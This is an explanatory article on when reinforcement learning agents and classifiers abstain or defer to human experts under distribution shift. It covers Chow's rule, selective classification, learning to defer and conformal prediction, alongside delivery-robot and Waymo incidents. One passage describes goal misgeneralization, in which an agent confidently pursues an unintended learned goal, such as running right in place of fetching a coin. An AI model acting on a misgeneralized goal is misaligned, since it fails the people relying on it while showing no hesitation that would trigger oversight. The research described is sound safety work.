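# Abstention and deferral for reinforcement learning agents under distribution shift

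## Acting, abstaining and handing over control

An automated system can abstain or defer when it may well get a decision wrong. A system that abstains makes no prediction or takes no action, and instead accepts a fixed penalty or uses a preset fallback. A system that defers passes the decision to an expert, either a person or a more capable machine, so the choice to defer also depends on how likely the expert is to be wrong. Much of the theory concerns classifiers, which are programs that label one input at a time. It is less clear how much of it applies to reinforcement learning agents, because they make long sequences of decisions, often in conditions that their training never included.

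In 2022, for example, a sidewalk delivery robot from Serve Robotics reached a Los Angeles street corner where yellow caution tape closed off the scene of a suspected school shooting. A remote operator had already taken over, as Serve's rules require at every intersection. According to TechCrunch's *This robot crossed a line it shouldn’t have because humans told it to* (2022), the operator paused at the tape, then drove through the scene when bystanders lifted the tape.

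Suppose instead that the robot reaches the tape with nobody at the controls, and that its training never included a closed street. It can drive on as usual, stop, ask a person to choose one action, or hand over control until somebody gives it back.

Stopping is a form of abstention. It is often safe, but events continue around a stopped robot. In June 2026 a DoorDash delivery robot drove into an active police operation in Arizona. DoorDash said that the robot had "stopped and waited safely", but no operator was at the scene. The police had to call the company, which sent a technician to remove the robot, as Geo News reported in *Robot refuses to leave active SWAT scene in Arizona* (2026). For a car in moving traffic, stopping safely is itself a task. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) gives automatic parking at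 the roadside as an example of a contingency action, and parking requires many competent actions in a row.

Asking for one action is a brief form of deferral. In the experiments in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), the agent decides at every time step whether to ask an expert, who then supplies the action for that step. The robotaxi company Waymo uses a weaker form of deferral. In an example from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a car encounters an unusual pattern of traffic cones and contacts a human agent to confirm which lane the cones are meant to close. The car stays in control throughout, and its software can use the advice or reject it.

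Handing over control goes further, since the expert keeps acting until control returns to the agent. Serve's operators do this remotely. Waymo's remote staff do not drive the cars, so a full handover needs someone in the driver's seat. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who got into a Waymo car and drove it out of the way. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) study the general problem in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*. In their setup, a trained agent, called the novice, and an expert take turns controlling one body, such as a robot or a video-game character. A coordination policy chooses which of the two acts at each step, so it must decide when to return control to the novice as well as when to hand it to the expert. Danesh and colleagues point out that much earlier work covered only the handover to the expert.

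### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

A state describes the situation at one moment. The delivery robot's state might include its position and speed, the people nearby, and whether there is tape across the pavement. An action is something the agent can do next, such as turning, braking or rolling forward. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of choosing each action in each state.

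After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that its designers attach to what happened. The return is the total reward collected over an episode, for example one delivery from pick-up to drop-off. Many formulas count later rewards for less. If r₁, r₂, r₃ are the rewards in order, the discounted return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Setting γ to 1 gives the plain total.

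A Markov decision process, or MDP, combines these pieces into one mathematical object. It consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the rule for rewards and, usually, a distribution over starting states. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. Real agents seldom see the whole state and have to act on an observation, such as a camera image.

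Reinforcement learning trains a policy by letting it act, often in simulation, and recording the rewards that follow. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make actions that lead to a higher return more likely, and the cycle repeats many times.

Training does not show a reinforcement learning agent which action was correct, so the agent learns about its task only from the rewards it receives. The trained policy also returns an action for any input, including inputs quite unlike those in training. For the agent to defer when an input is beyond its competence, its designers have to add a way to recognise such inputs.

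### How conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between training and deployment conditions. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) breaks one step of interaction into the mechanisms that generate it and identifies five possible sources of shift: the distribution of starting states, how states produce observations, how hardware and software carry out the policy, how actions change the state, and how outcomes produce rewards. For deferral, it is more useful to separate changes in what the agent observes, how the world responds, which goal the agent turns out to have learned, and what the expert does.

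A change in observation affects what the agent perceives but not the environment itself. Nasvytis and colleagues call this a sensory anomaly and give the example of dust or a smudge on a camera lens, which distorts a series of readings in the same way. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes an agent trained in daytime and then operated at night. In March 2026, two delivery robots in Chicago crashed into bus shelters within three days of each other. The engineers and company officials in GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) pointed to glass that was hard to see. Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, said that winter dirt and snow make the panes easier to detect, while rain can wash them clear. In such cases, the dangerous input may look emptier and more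 ordinary than the harmless one.

A change in dynamics, by contrast, can leave the image the same while altering how the world responds to the agent's actions. Nasvytis and colleagues call this a semantic anomaly and give altered gravity as an example. Tyre friction could be another, since a car on worn tyres may receive the same camera images as in training but need a longer distance to stop. No single image would reveal the difference. Detecting it requires letting the agent act and comparing the outcome with what its training would have led it to expect.

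The two kinds of change can also hide each other. Wibowo and colleagues construct a small example with two positions, left and right. In training, 70% of episodes begin on the left, and the camera shows the agent's position correctly. In deployment, only 30% begin on the left, but the camera image is flipped, so right looks like left. The agent observes "left" with probability 0.7 in both cases, so a monitor that tracks only the observations detects no change. Once the agent moves, the change can become detectable because its movements appear mirrored.

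The third kind of change concerns the goal. Training rewards may fit several goals equally well, so the agent may learn one that its designers did not intend. For example, an agent meant to fetch a coin may learn to run to the right because the coin was always there during training. Trinh and colleagues study this problem, called goal misgeneralization. The reward rule need not change for the problem to appear, because a new layout is enough to make the two goals require different actions. The agent may still act smoothly and with high confidence, so a rule that relies on signs of hesitation may not trigger.

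The last change is in the expert, which is not a separate category among the five sources listed by Wibowo and colleagues. Danesh and colleagues consider a novice that trains without an expert, so the expert's presence is new to it in deployment. An expert may steer into situations that the novice would never have reached alone and hand control back there. Experts also make mistakes. Serve's standard procedure was to reroute at barrier tape, a company spokesperson told Gizmodo, but the person supervising the robot believed that bystanders were waving it through. In the second Chicago crash, a remote operator chose to steer around a post and through the shelter. Coco Robotics, which runs that robot, said that muted light had made the glass hard to detect through its sensors. The operator probably had much the same poor view as the robot, in which case handing over control did little to fix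 the original problem.

An agent can meet unfamiliar data even when the world has not changed. Wibowo and colleagues describe obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule, so the agent keeps meeting new arrangements produced by the same process. A policy that improves will also reach states that its earlier versions seldom visited. The agent may still need help in such states because it has had little practice there. By contrast, many real shifts do not affect how well the agent performs.

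### The parts of a deferral system

Any rule for deferring has a score, a threshold, a fallback and a penalty for asking for help. The score is the number the rule uses to decide whether to defer, such as a confidence level or a measure of how anomalous the current observation is. The threshold is the score at which the agent stops acting alone. The fallback is what happens then, whether a halt, a single action from an expert or a full handover. The penalty accounts for the expert's time and effort, along with any delay.

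Serve's rule for obstacles, as TechCrunch described it in 2022, has all of these parts. If a robot met something like a construction zone or a fallen tree and could not find a way around it within 30 seconds, a human operator took control. The score is the time spent stuck, the threshold is 30 seconds, the fallback is remote driving, and the drawback is that it takes up the operator's attention. The score is crude but easy to understand. It doesn't detect dangers that don't hold the robot up. If the robot's sensors miss a pane of glass, the robot keeps driving towards it and the rule doesn't call an operator.

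Trinh and colleagues build a more typical version. One of their scores is the probability that the policy assigns to its most probable action. They run the agent in its training environment, record this probability at every step, and use percentiles of the recorded values as thresholds. With the threshold at the 20th percentile, the agent asks for help whenever its top probability is lower than it was in 80% of training steps. Raising the percentile makes the agent ask for help more often. With an anomaly measure, the agent instead defers when the score is above the threshold.

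Researchers handle the cost of help in different ways. Danesh and colleagues subtract it from the reward. On each step that the expert controls, the system receives

R(s, a) − αR̄

where R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s, R̄ is the average reward per action that the expert earns in the test environment, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the user picks. If the expert typically collects 10 points over 50 steps, R̄ is 0.2. With α at 0.5, each step of help costs 0.1, and an episode left entirely to the expert nets about 5 points. With α at 1 it nets about zero. Trinh and colleagues leave the cost out of the reward, on the grounds that it varies too much between applications. They report performance against the share of time steps on which the agent asks, and readers can then apply whatever price suits their own case.

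Both approaches assume that a request places about the same burden on the people answering it whenever it comes. But a shift tends to affect many agents at once, so requests may become more burdensome just when conditions change. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43 cars. That is workable while requests are rare and arrive independently. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that these requests spiked and formed a backlog, and that the delays sometimes added to the congestion. Waymo had designed the confirmations as a precaution for its early deployment, and they had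 worked in smaller outages. The company responded with updates that give the cars more information about power cuts, so that they can proceed more decisively.

### Calibration and the central question

A predictor is calibrated on a given distribution if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. Of 100 predictions made at 80%, about 80 should be right. If only 60 are, the predictor is overconfident at that level, and a threshold set on the assumption that the 80% is accurate will let through 40 errors instead of the 20 the designer intended.

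A calibrated score can still be useless for deferral if it doesn't separate the cases where the agent will succeed from those where it will fail. For example, if a robot succeeds on 80 of every 100 streets and predicts an 80% chance of success on each, its predictions are perfectly calibrated but don't show which 20 streets it should leave to someone else.

Calibration is harder to assess in reinforcement learning because there is usually no correct label against which to check a prediction. A policy that puts probability 0.9 on driving straight ahead will do so nine times in ten, but the 0.9 is not an estimate of how likely that action is to be right. Calibration in the strict sense requires forecasts of an event that can turn out true or false, such as "this delivery will arrive without a collision", which can then be compared with what happened. The percentile thresholds of Trinh and colleagues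 fix how often the agent would have asked for help in training, but they do not measure how often it would have been wrong.

In either sense, calibration measured on one distribution may not hold on another. For example, a robot might defer when it estimates less than a 70% chance of getting through a street. In its training city, 80 of 100 streets with an orange sign were passable, so it assigns 80% to any street with that sign. In another city, crews use the same sign only for full closures, and perhaps 10 in 100 such streets are passable. The robot still assigns 80% because the sign looks the same, so it drives on even though the share of passable streets is now far below its threshold.

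A deferral trigger (a score and its threshold) that designers calibrated in training will still work after conditions change only if several requirements are met. The score must react to the change, and react more strongly to changes that would reduce the agent's reward than to harmless ones, such as a newly painted wall. The threshold must still be suitable even though the shift may have stretched or compressed the range of scores. The expert, starting from the state in which the agent gives up control, must also do better than the agent would have done, by enough to justify the help.

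## How classifiers decide when to abstain or defer

In stable conditions, the best threshold for a classifier to abstain can be calculated exactly. The class it assigns to one input doesn't affect the next input, so each decision only requires comparing the expected losses from answering and abstaining.

### A fixed price for abstaining

The standard rule for abstention comes from Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. Chow had already derived a version of it in 1957, as *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) notes. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs c. Write p(y | x) for the probability that input x belongs to class y. A classifier that answers y will be wrong with probability 1 − p(y | x), so its best answer is the most probable class, and the expected cost of that answer is 1 − max p(y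 | x). Abstaining costs c on every input. The classifier should therefore abstain when

1 − max p(y | x) > c, or equivalently when max p(y | x) < 1 − c.

If the loss from abstaining, c, is 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. For an input whose top probability is 0.7, answering has an expected loss of 0.3, so the classifier abstains and reduces its expected loss by 0.1. At exactly 0.8, the two choices have the same expected loss. With only two classes, the top probability can't fall below 0.5, so if c is greater than 0.5, the classifier should always answer.

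When some errors are worse than others, the classifier should abstain whenever the expected loss of its best answer exceeds c, the loss from abstaining. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) sets out a form of this rule. Suppose a delivery robot has to classify a street as open or closed. Calling a closed street open incurs a loss of 5, and calling an open street closed incurs a loss of 1. If the street is open with probability 0.9, the expected loss is 0.5 for answering "open" and 0.9 for answering "closed". With c at 0.2, the robot should abstain, even though its top probability is 0.9.

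Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. Suppose the designers lower the threshold slightly from 0.8. Each newly accepted input has about a 20% chance of a wrong answer, so accepting another 1% of all inputs adds errors on about 0.2% of all inputs. Adding up such steps gives the total error rate without any labelled data, provided the probabilities are right.

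A trained classifier only estimates those probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* reports that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimates are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example, if a classifier overstates its probabilities for only one class, a stricter threshold for that class can compensate without causing needless rejections in the others.

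### Setting an error rate or a workload instead

Chow's rule needs a penalty for abstention in the same units as the penalty for an error. That penalty can be hard to specify, as when an autopilot disengages and hands the car back to its driver, an example from *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017). Geifman and El-Yaniv instead use a framework from a 2010 paper by Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener, in which a selective classifier consists of a classifier and a selection function that accepts or rejects each input. Coverage is the share of inputs accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among them. A selective classifier that accepts 800 of 1,000 images and misclassifies 16 of those 800 has 80% coverage and 2% selective risk. Plotting selective risk against coverage as the acceptance threshold varies gives the risk-coverage curve, which shows a designer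 the coverage available at any error rate.

The designer can then cap the selective risk and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise the risk. Franc and colleagues proved that both problems have the same kind of solution as Chow's, but with a different threshold. The system should use the classifier with the lowest expected loss, accept inputs whose expected loss is below the threshold and reject those above it. Because the cap applies to the average risk over accepted inputs, the threshold for a single input can be higher than the cap. For example, if 900 inputs each have a 1% chance of error and another 100 each have an 11% chance, accepting all 1,000 leads to 20 expected errors, which just meets a cap of 2%.

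A score only has to rank inputs correctly from least to most likely to be misclassified, because a suitable threshold can then produce the best split between accepted and rejected inputs. The usual score for a neural network is its highest softmax output. Softmax turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1, which look like probabilities but may be badly calibrated. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared this score with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with random units switched off and measures how much the output varies. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the softmax score gave an error rate of 10% at 60% coverage, while dropout gave more than 20%. The two scores did almost equally well on two datasets of smaller images.

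To choose the threshold, Geifman and El-Yaniv take a trained classifier and a labelled sample that wasn't used to train it. Their algorithm sorts the sample by confidence, tries a threshold in the middle and counts the errors among the inputs above it. A low error count could be luck, so the algorithm calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. If the true rate were as high as this bound, there would be only a small probability of seeing so few errors. If the bound is below the target, the algorithm tries a more lenient threshold, and otherwise a stricter one. It halves the remaining range each time, so a sample of 5,000 needs 13 steps. To keep the total chance of a false guarantee below δ, the algorithm allows a chance of only δ/13 at each step.

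Such a bound requires a lot of data. With δ at 0.001, 500 accepted examples without an error establish only that the true error rate is below about 1.9%, because a classifier with that error rate would get all 500 right with probability 0.981⁵⁰⁰, or about δ/13.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the classifier was right 93.5% of the time when it answered everything. With a target error rate of 1%, it answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. Coverage, the share of images answered, was much lower on harder tasks. With a target of 2%, it was 21% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 26% on ImageNet with the better of two networks. In every test that Geifman and El-Yaniv report, the error rate stayed below the bound. The guarantee holds for any score, but a poor one may leave little coverage or make the target unreachable. The guarantee assumes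 that future inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled sample.

### Training the classifier to abstain

A classifier trained in the ordinary way uses some of its capacity on inputs it will later reject. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, compare this to an exam in which students must answer five of ten questions. A student who studies only the five easiest topics may well do better than one who studies all ten.

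SelectiveNet is a single neural network with three outputs. One predicts the class, and a second gives a selection score between 0 and 1. The third, an auxiliary output, predicts the class of every input, including those that the network would reject. For a target coverage c, the training loss for the first two outputs is

selective risk + λ · max(0, c − coverage)²

where each example's error counts in proportion to its selection score, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In the experiments λ was 32. If the target is 0.8 and the network accepts only 0.7 of the training examples, the penalty is 32 × 0.1² = 0.32. Without a penalty, the network could lower its loss by rejecting almost everything. The auxiliary output has a separate loss of its own, with equal weight, which covers the whole training set. Geifman and El-Yaniv found this essential, because otherwise the network concentrates on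 a fraction of the examples before it has learned useful features, and overfits to the wrong ones.

Even so, coverage on new data tends to differ from the target. A network trained for 75% coverage accepted 80% of the CIFAR-10 test images. To correct this, Geifman and El-Yaniv record the selection scores on held-out images and set the threshold at the 25th percentile of those scores, so that the network accepts three quarters of the images. The correction needs no labels, but without them it can't guarantee anything about errors.

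After the correction, SelectiveNet had an error rate of 0.86% at 80% coverage, compared with 1.05% for softmax confidence from an ordinary network. At 70% coverage, the error rates were 0.32% and 0.42%. SelectiveNet had fewer errors at every coverage level below 100%, but at 80% the difference was about two errors per 1,000 accepted images, and each level required training a separate network.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares classifiers with a perfect ordering, which would accept every correct answer before any wrong one. With this ordering, a classifier that is right on 93% of inputs could cover that 93% without making an error. On CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet and softmax confidence both have about that accuracy at full coverage, but they still make errors at 70% coverage. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the shortfall to inherently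 ambiguous inputs, classifiers too simple for the task, scores that rank inputs in the wrong order, chance variation in finite samples, and a remainder that includes imperfect training and distribution shift.

Rabanser and Papernot also find that the usual recalibration methods do little to close the gap. Temperature scaling improves calibration by dividing the network's raw outputs by a constant, but it seldom changes how inputs rank by confidence. If it turns confidences of 0.95 and 0.85 into 0.80 and 0.65, the first input still ranks above the second, and a threshold set for 80% coverage accepts the same inputs as before. Chow's rule can benefit from recalibration because it compares the probability itself with 1 − c. In their experiments with image and language tasks, the ranking improved meaningfully only with recalibration methods that also used features of the input.

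### Comparing the model with the expert

None of these rules accounts for who handles the rejected inputs. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a model that detects melanoma but is unreliable on a type that lacks pigment. A rule based on confidence alone would pass these cases to a doctor, even if the doctor is less accurate on them than the model. Madras and colleagues instead propose learning to defer, in which the penalty for passing on an input includes the loss from the expert's mistakes. Abstention with a fixed penalty is the special case in which the expert's loss is the same on every input.

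Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the optimal rule for the case where every error costs 1. Let m(x) be the probability that the model's best answer to input x is right, and e(x) the probability that the expert's answer to the same input is right. If help is free, the system should defer when e(x) is at least m(x). If each request costs k, deferring has an expected cost of 1 − e(x) + k and keeping the case has an expected cost of 1 − m(x), so deferral pays when

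e(x) − m(x) > k.

Two cases show how this departs from Chow's rule:

| Model right | Expert right | Cost of help | Expected cost if the model decides | Expected cost if the expert decides | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.35 | Keep |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08 | Defer |

Chow's rule with c at 0.2 would do the opposite in both cases, abstaining at 0.70 and predicting at 0.90, because its threshold is 0.8.

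This comparison should use the expert's accuracy on similar inputs rather than their average accuracy. In one experiment, Mozannar and Sontag simulated a human annotator by sampling from crowdworkers' labels for CIFAR-10 images. The annotator was right 95% of the time overall, but 91% on cats and 98% on horses. If the model has a 94% chance of being right, the system should keep a typical cat picture and defer a typical horse picture. An expert may also have information that the model lacks, such as the results of further medical tests. The system then has to predict from the model's input alone when that information would help.

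### Learning the deferral rule

In practice, designers know neither m(x) nor e(x), so the system has to learn the rule from examples, each with an input, its correct label and the expert's answer. The simplest approach is to train a classifier and a second model that predicts whether the expert will be right, then defer whenever the second model's confidence is higher than the classifier's. Mozannar and Sontag acknowledge that this leads to the optimal rule if data are plentiful and the models are flexible enough.

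The argument for joint training applies when data or capacity is limited. Suppose the inputs fall into two groups, the expert is perfect on the larger group, and the classifier can separate classes only with a straight line. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups at once, and the resulting line may suit neither. Joint training allows the system to leave the larger group to the expert and fit the line to the smaller one.

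Joint training can't minimise the number of errors directly. A tiny change to a network's weights usually leaves all its decisions unchanged, so the error count can't be used to work out which way to adjust them. Mozannar and Sontag therefore use a surrogate loss, a smooth function that is easier to minimise. Their loss is consistent, which means that the decisions that minimise it also minimise the expected number of errors.

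They add a "defer" output to the network's class outputs and apply softmax to all of them together. Let s_y be the softmax output for the correct class and s_d the one for deferral. The loss on a single example is

−log s_y if the expert is wrong, and −log s_y − log s_d if the expert is right.

Training always raises the output for the correct class, but it raises the deferral output only on examples that the expert gets right. In use, the system defers when the deferral output is the highest. For inputs in the table's first case, the model's best class is correct with probability 0.70 and the expert is right with probability 0.65. The average loss is lowest when the outputs are proportional to these probabilities, at 0.70/1.65 ≈ 0.42 for the class and 0.65/1.65 ≈ 0.39 for deferral. The class output is higher, so the system keeps the case, which is the right decision because the model is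 more likely to be correct than the expert. When requests have a price, designers can use a more general version of the loss that includes the cost of each option.

A consistent loss does not by itself solve the problem of limited capacity. In 200 trials on artificial data with two groups and linear models, Mozannar and Sontag found that joint training with the basic loss only matched separately trained confidence scores. Joint training beat those scores by an average of 6.4 percentage points of accuracy when the loss no longer rewarded the classifier for fitting examples that the expert already got right.

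With neural networks on CIFAR-10, the benefit of joint over separate training depended on the amount of data. For a simulated expert who knew five of the ten classes and guessed on the rest, joint training on 2,000 images gave 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for separate training. With the full training set, the average advantage across simulated experts was about one percentage point.

The experiment with the simulated annotator is closer to how such a system might be built, because only 5,000 images came with the annotator's answers. Mozannar and Sontag trained a model to predict where the annotator would err and used its predictions for the other 50,000. Their joint system reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 95.1% for separate training and 95.2% for the annotator alone. But the joint system handled only 52% of the images itself, while the separately trained one handled 79%, so it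 gained 1.2 points of accuracy by deferring on an extra 28% of images. This comparison included no penalty for deferring. With a penalty above about 0.04 of an error per deferral (0.012 divided by 0.28), the separately trained system would have done better overall, although the joint system could also have been retrained with that penalty in its loss.

Deferral can also widen the gap in error rates between groups. In a test on abusive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. This gap in false-positive rates was 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups. It rose to 0.45 when confidence scores decided which of the two answered, and joint training did not significantly reduce it.

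Research on these losses continues. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), for example, concerns systems that can choose among several experts.

### Asking when more than one answer is plausible

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels for each input instead of a single answer. The designers choose how often the set should contain the correct label. If the set has one member, the system can act on it, and if it has several, the system can ask for help. The most common version is split conformal prediction, which *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) credits to Papadopoulos and colleagues. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the steps for a classifier:

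1. Set aside n labelled examples that the model did not train on, say 500, and choose a tolerable error rate α, say 0.1.
2. Give each example a score of 1 minus the model's softmax output for the correct class. The score is high when the model gave the correct class little support.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here 501 × 0.9 is 450.9, so it is the 451st score. Call its value q.
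4. For a new input, put every class with a softmax output of at least 1 − q into the set.

If q is 0.75, a class needs an output of at least 0.25 to enter the set. The system acts when the set contains a single class, as with outputs of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and defers when it contains two, as with outputs of 0.48, 0.40 and 0.12. The same procedure works for any score that measures how badly a label fits an input. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the general definition, in which the set contains every label whose score is at most q.

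The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new example comes from the same distribution as the 500 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined ranking. The set contains the correct class when the score takes one of the lowest 451 places, which has a probability of 451/501, or just over 90%. The formal condition is exchangeability, meaning that the order of the examples carries no information. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that the guarantee does not require the model to be correct, but a bad model produces larger sets. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even random scores would satisfy the guarantee, because the sets would grow until they contained the correct label often enough. A system built on such sets would ask for help most of the time.

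*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to robots that plan with a language model. In one example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there are several bowls on the counter, one of them metal. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option for anything not on the list. The model's probabilities for the five options replace the softmax outputs, and Ren and colleagues calibrate on 400 labelled scenarios. If the set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise a person picks the right option from the set, or stops the robot if the right option is missing. For plans with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences, because each action affects what the robot encounters next.

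If the person always chooses correctly, the robot fails only when the set leaves out the right option, so sets that contain it 90% of the time give a success rate of at least 90%. In the experiments, the robots needed 10% to 24% less help than with the baseline methods.

The 90% is an average over all inputs, so the error rate can exceed 10% on the inputs that the system handles alone, which are those whose sets have one member. Out of 1,000 sets, about 100 may miss the correct label. If 600 sets have one member and all the misses are among them, the system is wrong on about 17% of the cases that it handles itself. The conformal literature calls the 90% "coverage", which is different from the share of cases that the system handles. The average can also hide differences between groups. Angelopoulos and Bates note that coverage under the simple score in step 2 tends to be below the chosen rate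 on hard groups and above it on easy ones. A guarantee for each individual input is impossible without assumptions about the distribution, according to *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*.

The size of the set also does not depend on the expert's accuracy or the price of help. In the melanoma example, a case with two diagnoses in its set would go to the doctor even if the doctor were less accurate than the model.

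### What each method assumes

The methods need different data and give different assurances in return:

| Method | What designers must supply | Main assumption | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | A price for abstaining and the probability of each class | The probabilities are correct for each input | The lowest expected cost |
| Threshold from a held-out sample | A trained classifier and new labelled examples | Future inputs come from the same distribution as the sample | A cap on selective risk, with a small chance of failure |
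| SelectiveNet | Labelled training data and unlabelled held-out inputs | Future inputs come from the same distribution as both | Roughly the chosen coverage, with no cap on errors |
| Learning to defer | Labelled training data with an expert's answers | Future inputs and the expert's behaviour both match the data | Lower expected cost for model and expert together |
| Split conformal prediction | A trained model and new labelled examples | The new examples and future inputs are exchangeable | Sets that contain the correct label at the chosen rate |

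The expert's answers are often the hardest of these to obtain. Mozannar and Sontag consider it unrealistic to collect them for every example in a large dataset. Madras and colleagues suggest collecting answers from many people instead of one expert, since people tend to make similar mistakes. That would make the data easier to gather, but the resulting rule would fit a typical expert, whose strengths may differ from those of the person who answers the request. Even if the expert stays the same, distribution shift can make the assumptions about future inputs wrong.

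## What distribution shift does to a calibrated threshold

A classifier can lose its calibration without changing, because calibration depends on the mix of inputs as well as on the model. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to its predictions on two kinds of image, and is right on 98% of the clear ones and 82% of the blurred ones. In training the two kinds are equally common, so the model is right 90% of the time and is perfectly calibrated at that level. If nine in ten images are blurred in deployment, and its accuracy on each kind stays the same, it is right only 83.6% of the time.

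A model that output the true probability for each input would have given 98% for clear images and 82% for blurred ones. Chow's rule would then keep working for any mix of the two, as long as the relation between inputs and labels stayed the same.

New types of input can do more damage. Suppose that in training 80% of inputs pass the confidence threshold and 5% of those are wrong. In deployment, 30% of inputs are of a new type. The model is confident on all of them, so they all pass, but it gets only half of them right. As percentages of all deployment inputs, the results are:

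| Type of input | Share of inputs | Accepted | Accepted and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 70% | 56% | 2.8% |
| New | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| Total | 100% | 86% | 17.8% |

Coverage rises from 80% to 86%, while selective risk rises from 5% to 17.8/86, or about 21%. The abstention rate falls from 20% to 14%, which looks like an improvement to anyone monitoring it. If the model instead accepted 80% of the new inputs, coverage would stay at 80% and the abstention rate at 20%, but selective risk would still rise to 18.5%.

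A stricter threshold helps only if the new inputs tend to have lower confidence than the familiar ones. If scores above the old threshold are distributed the same way for both, a stricter threshold removes the same proportion of each.

### Measurements on shifted data

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early, large comparison of confidence scores under shift. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on images with 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five levels of intensity. They measured calibration mainly by expected calibration error, which is the gap between average confidence and accuracy within groups of predictions with similar confidence, averaged across groups in proportion to their size. An error of 0.10 means confidence and accuracy differ by 10 percentage points on average.

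The table gives the median and upper quartile of this error across the distorted versions of each dataset:

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

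Ovadia and colleagues fitted the temperature on ordinary validation images. The adjustment still helped on distorted images, but on a quarter of the CIFAR-10 distortions the remaining calibration error was at least 18 points. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting points, held up best on images, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten.

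Neither temperature scaling nor ensembling was reliable on every kind of data. In a test on advertising clicks, Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift by replacing some category values at random. Temperature scaling raised the median calibration error from 0.097 for the unadjusted network to 0.113, and the ensemble's median was 0.100.

In another of their tests, which is closer to a deferral rule, classifiers learned to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences, then received a mix of sequences from those classes and 60 others. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right. A system that deferred only when its confidence was below 90% would have been wrong in more than a third of the cases it handled itself.

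Training a classifier to abstain doesn't remove the problem. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) trained SelectiveNet on handwritten images of eight lower-case letters. On ordinary letters it rejected 21% and had an error rate of 0.02%. For a harder test, they took one misclassified example of each letter and made 3,000 copies, each with a single pixel slightly altered. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary letters. SelectiveNet's rejection rate rose only to 24%, but its reported error rate was 77%. That error rate probably covers only the altered letters, since SelectiveNet rarely misread the ordinary letters that made up the other half of the test set.

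When the added letters were capitals instead, SelectiveNet's rejection rate rose sharply to 46%, and its error rate was only 0.81%. Its rejection rate had hardly changed under the other shift, where it performed poorly.

### Collecting new labels

The most direct repair is to label some inputs from the new conditions and recalibrate. A small sample can reveal that the error rate has risen. In the example with the new type of input, 100 labelled cases from above the threshold would contain about 21 errors instead of the expected 5. Certifying a low error rate takes far more data, as it did for the original threshold under Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound.

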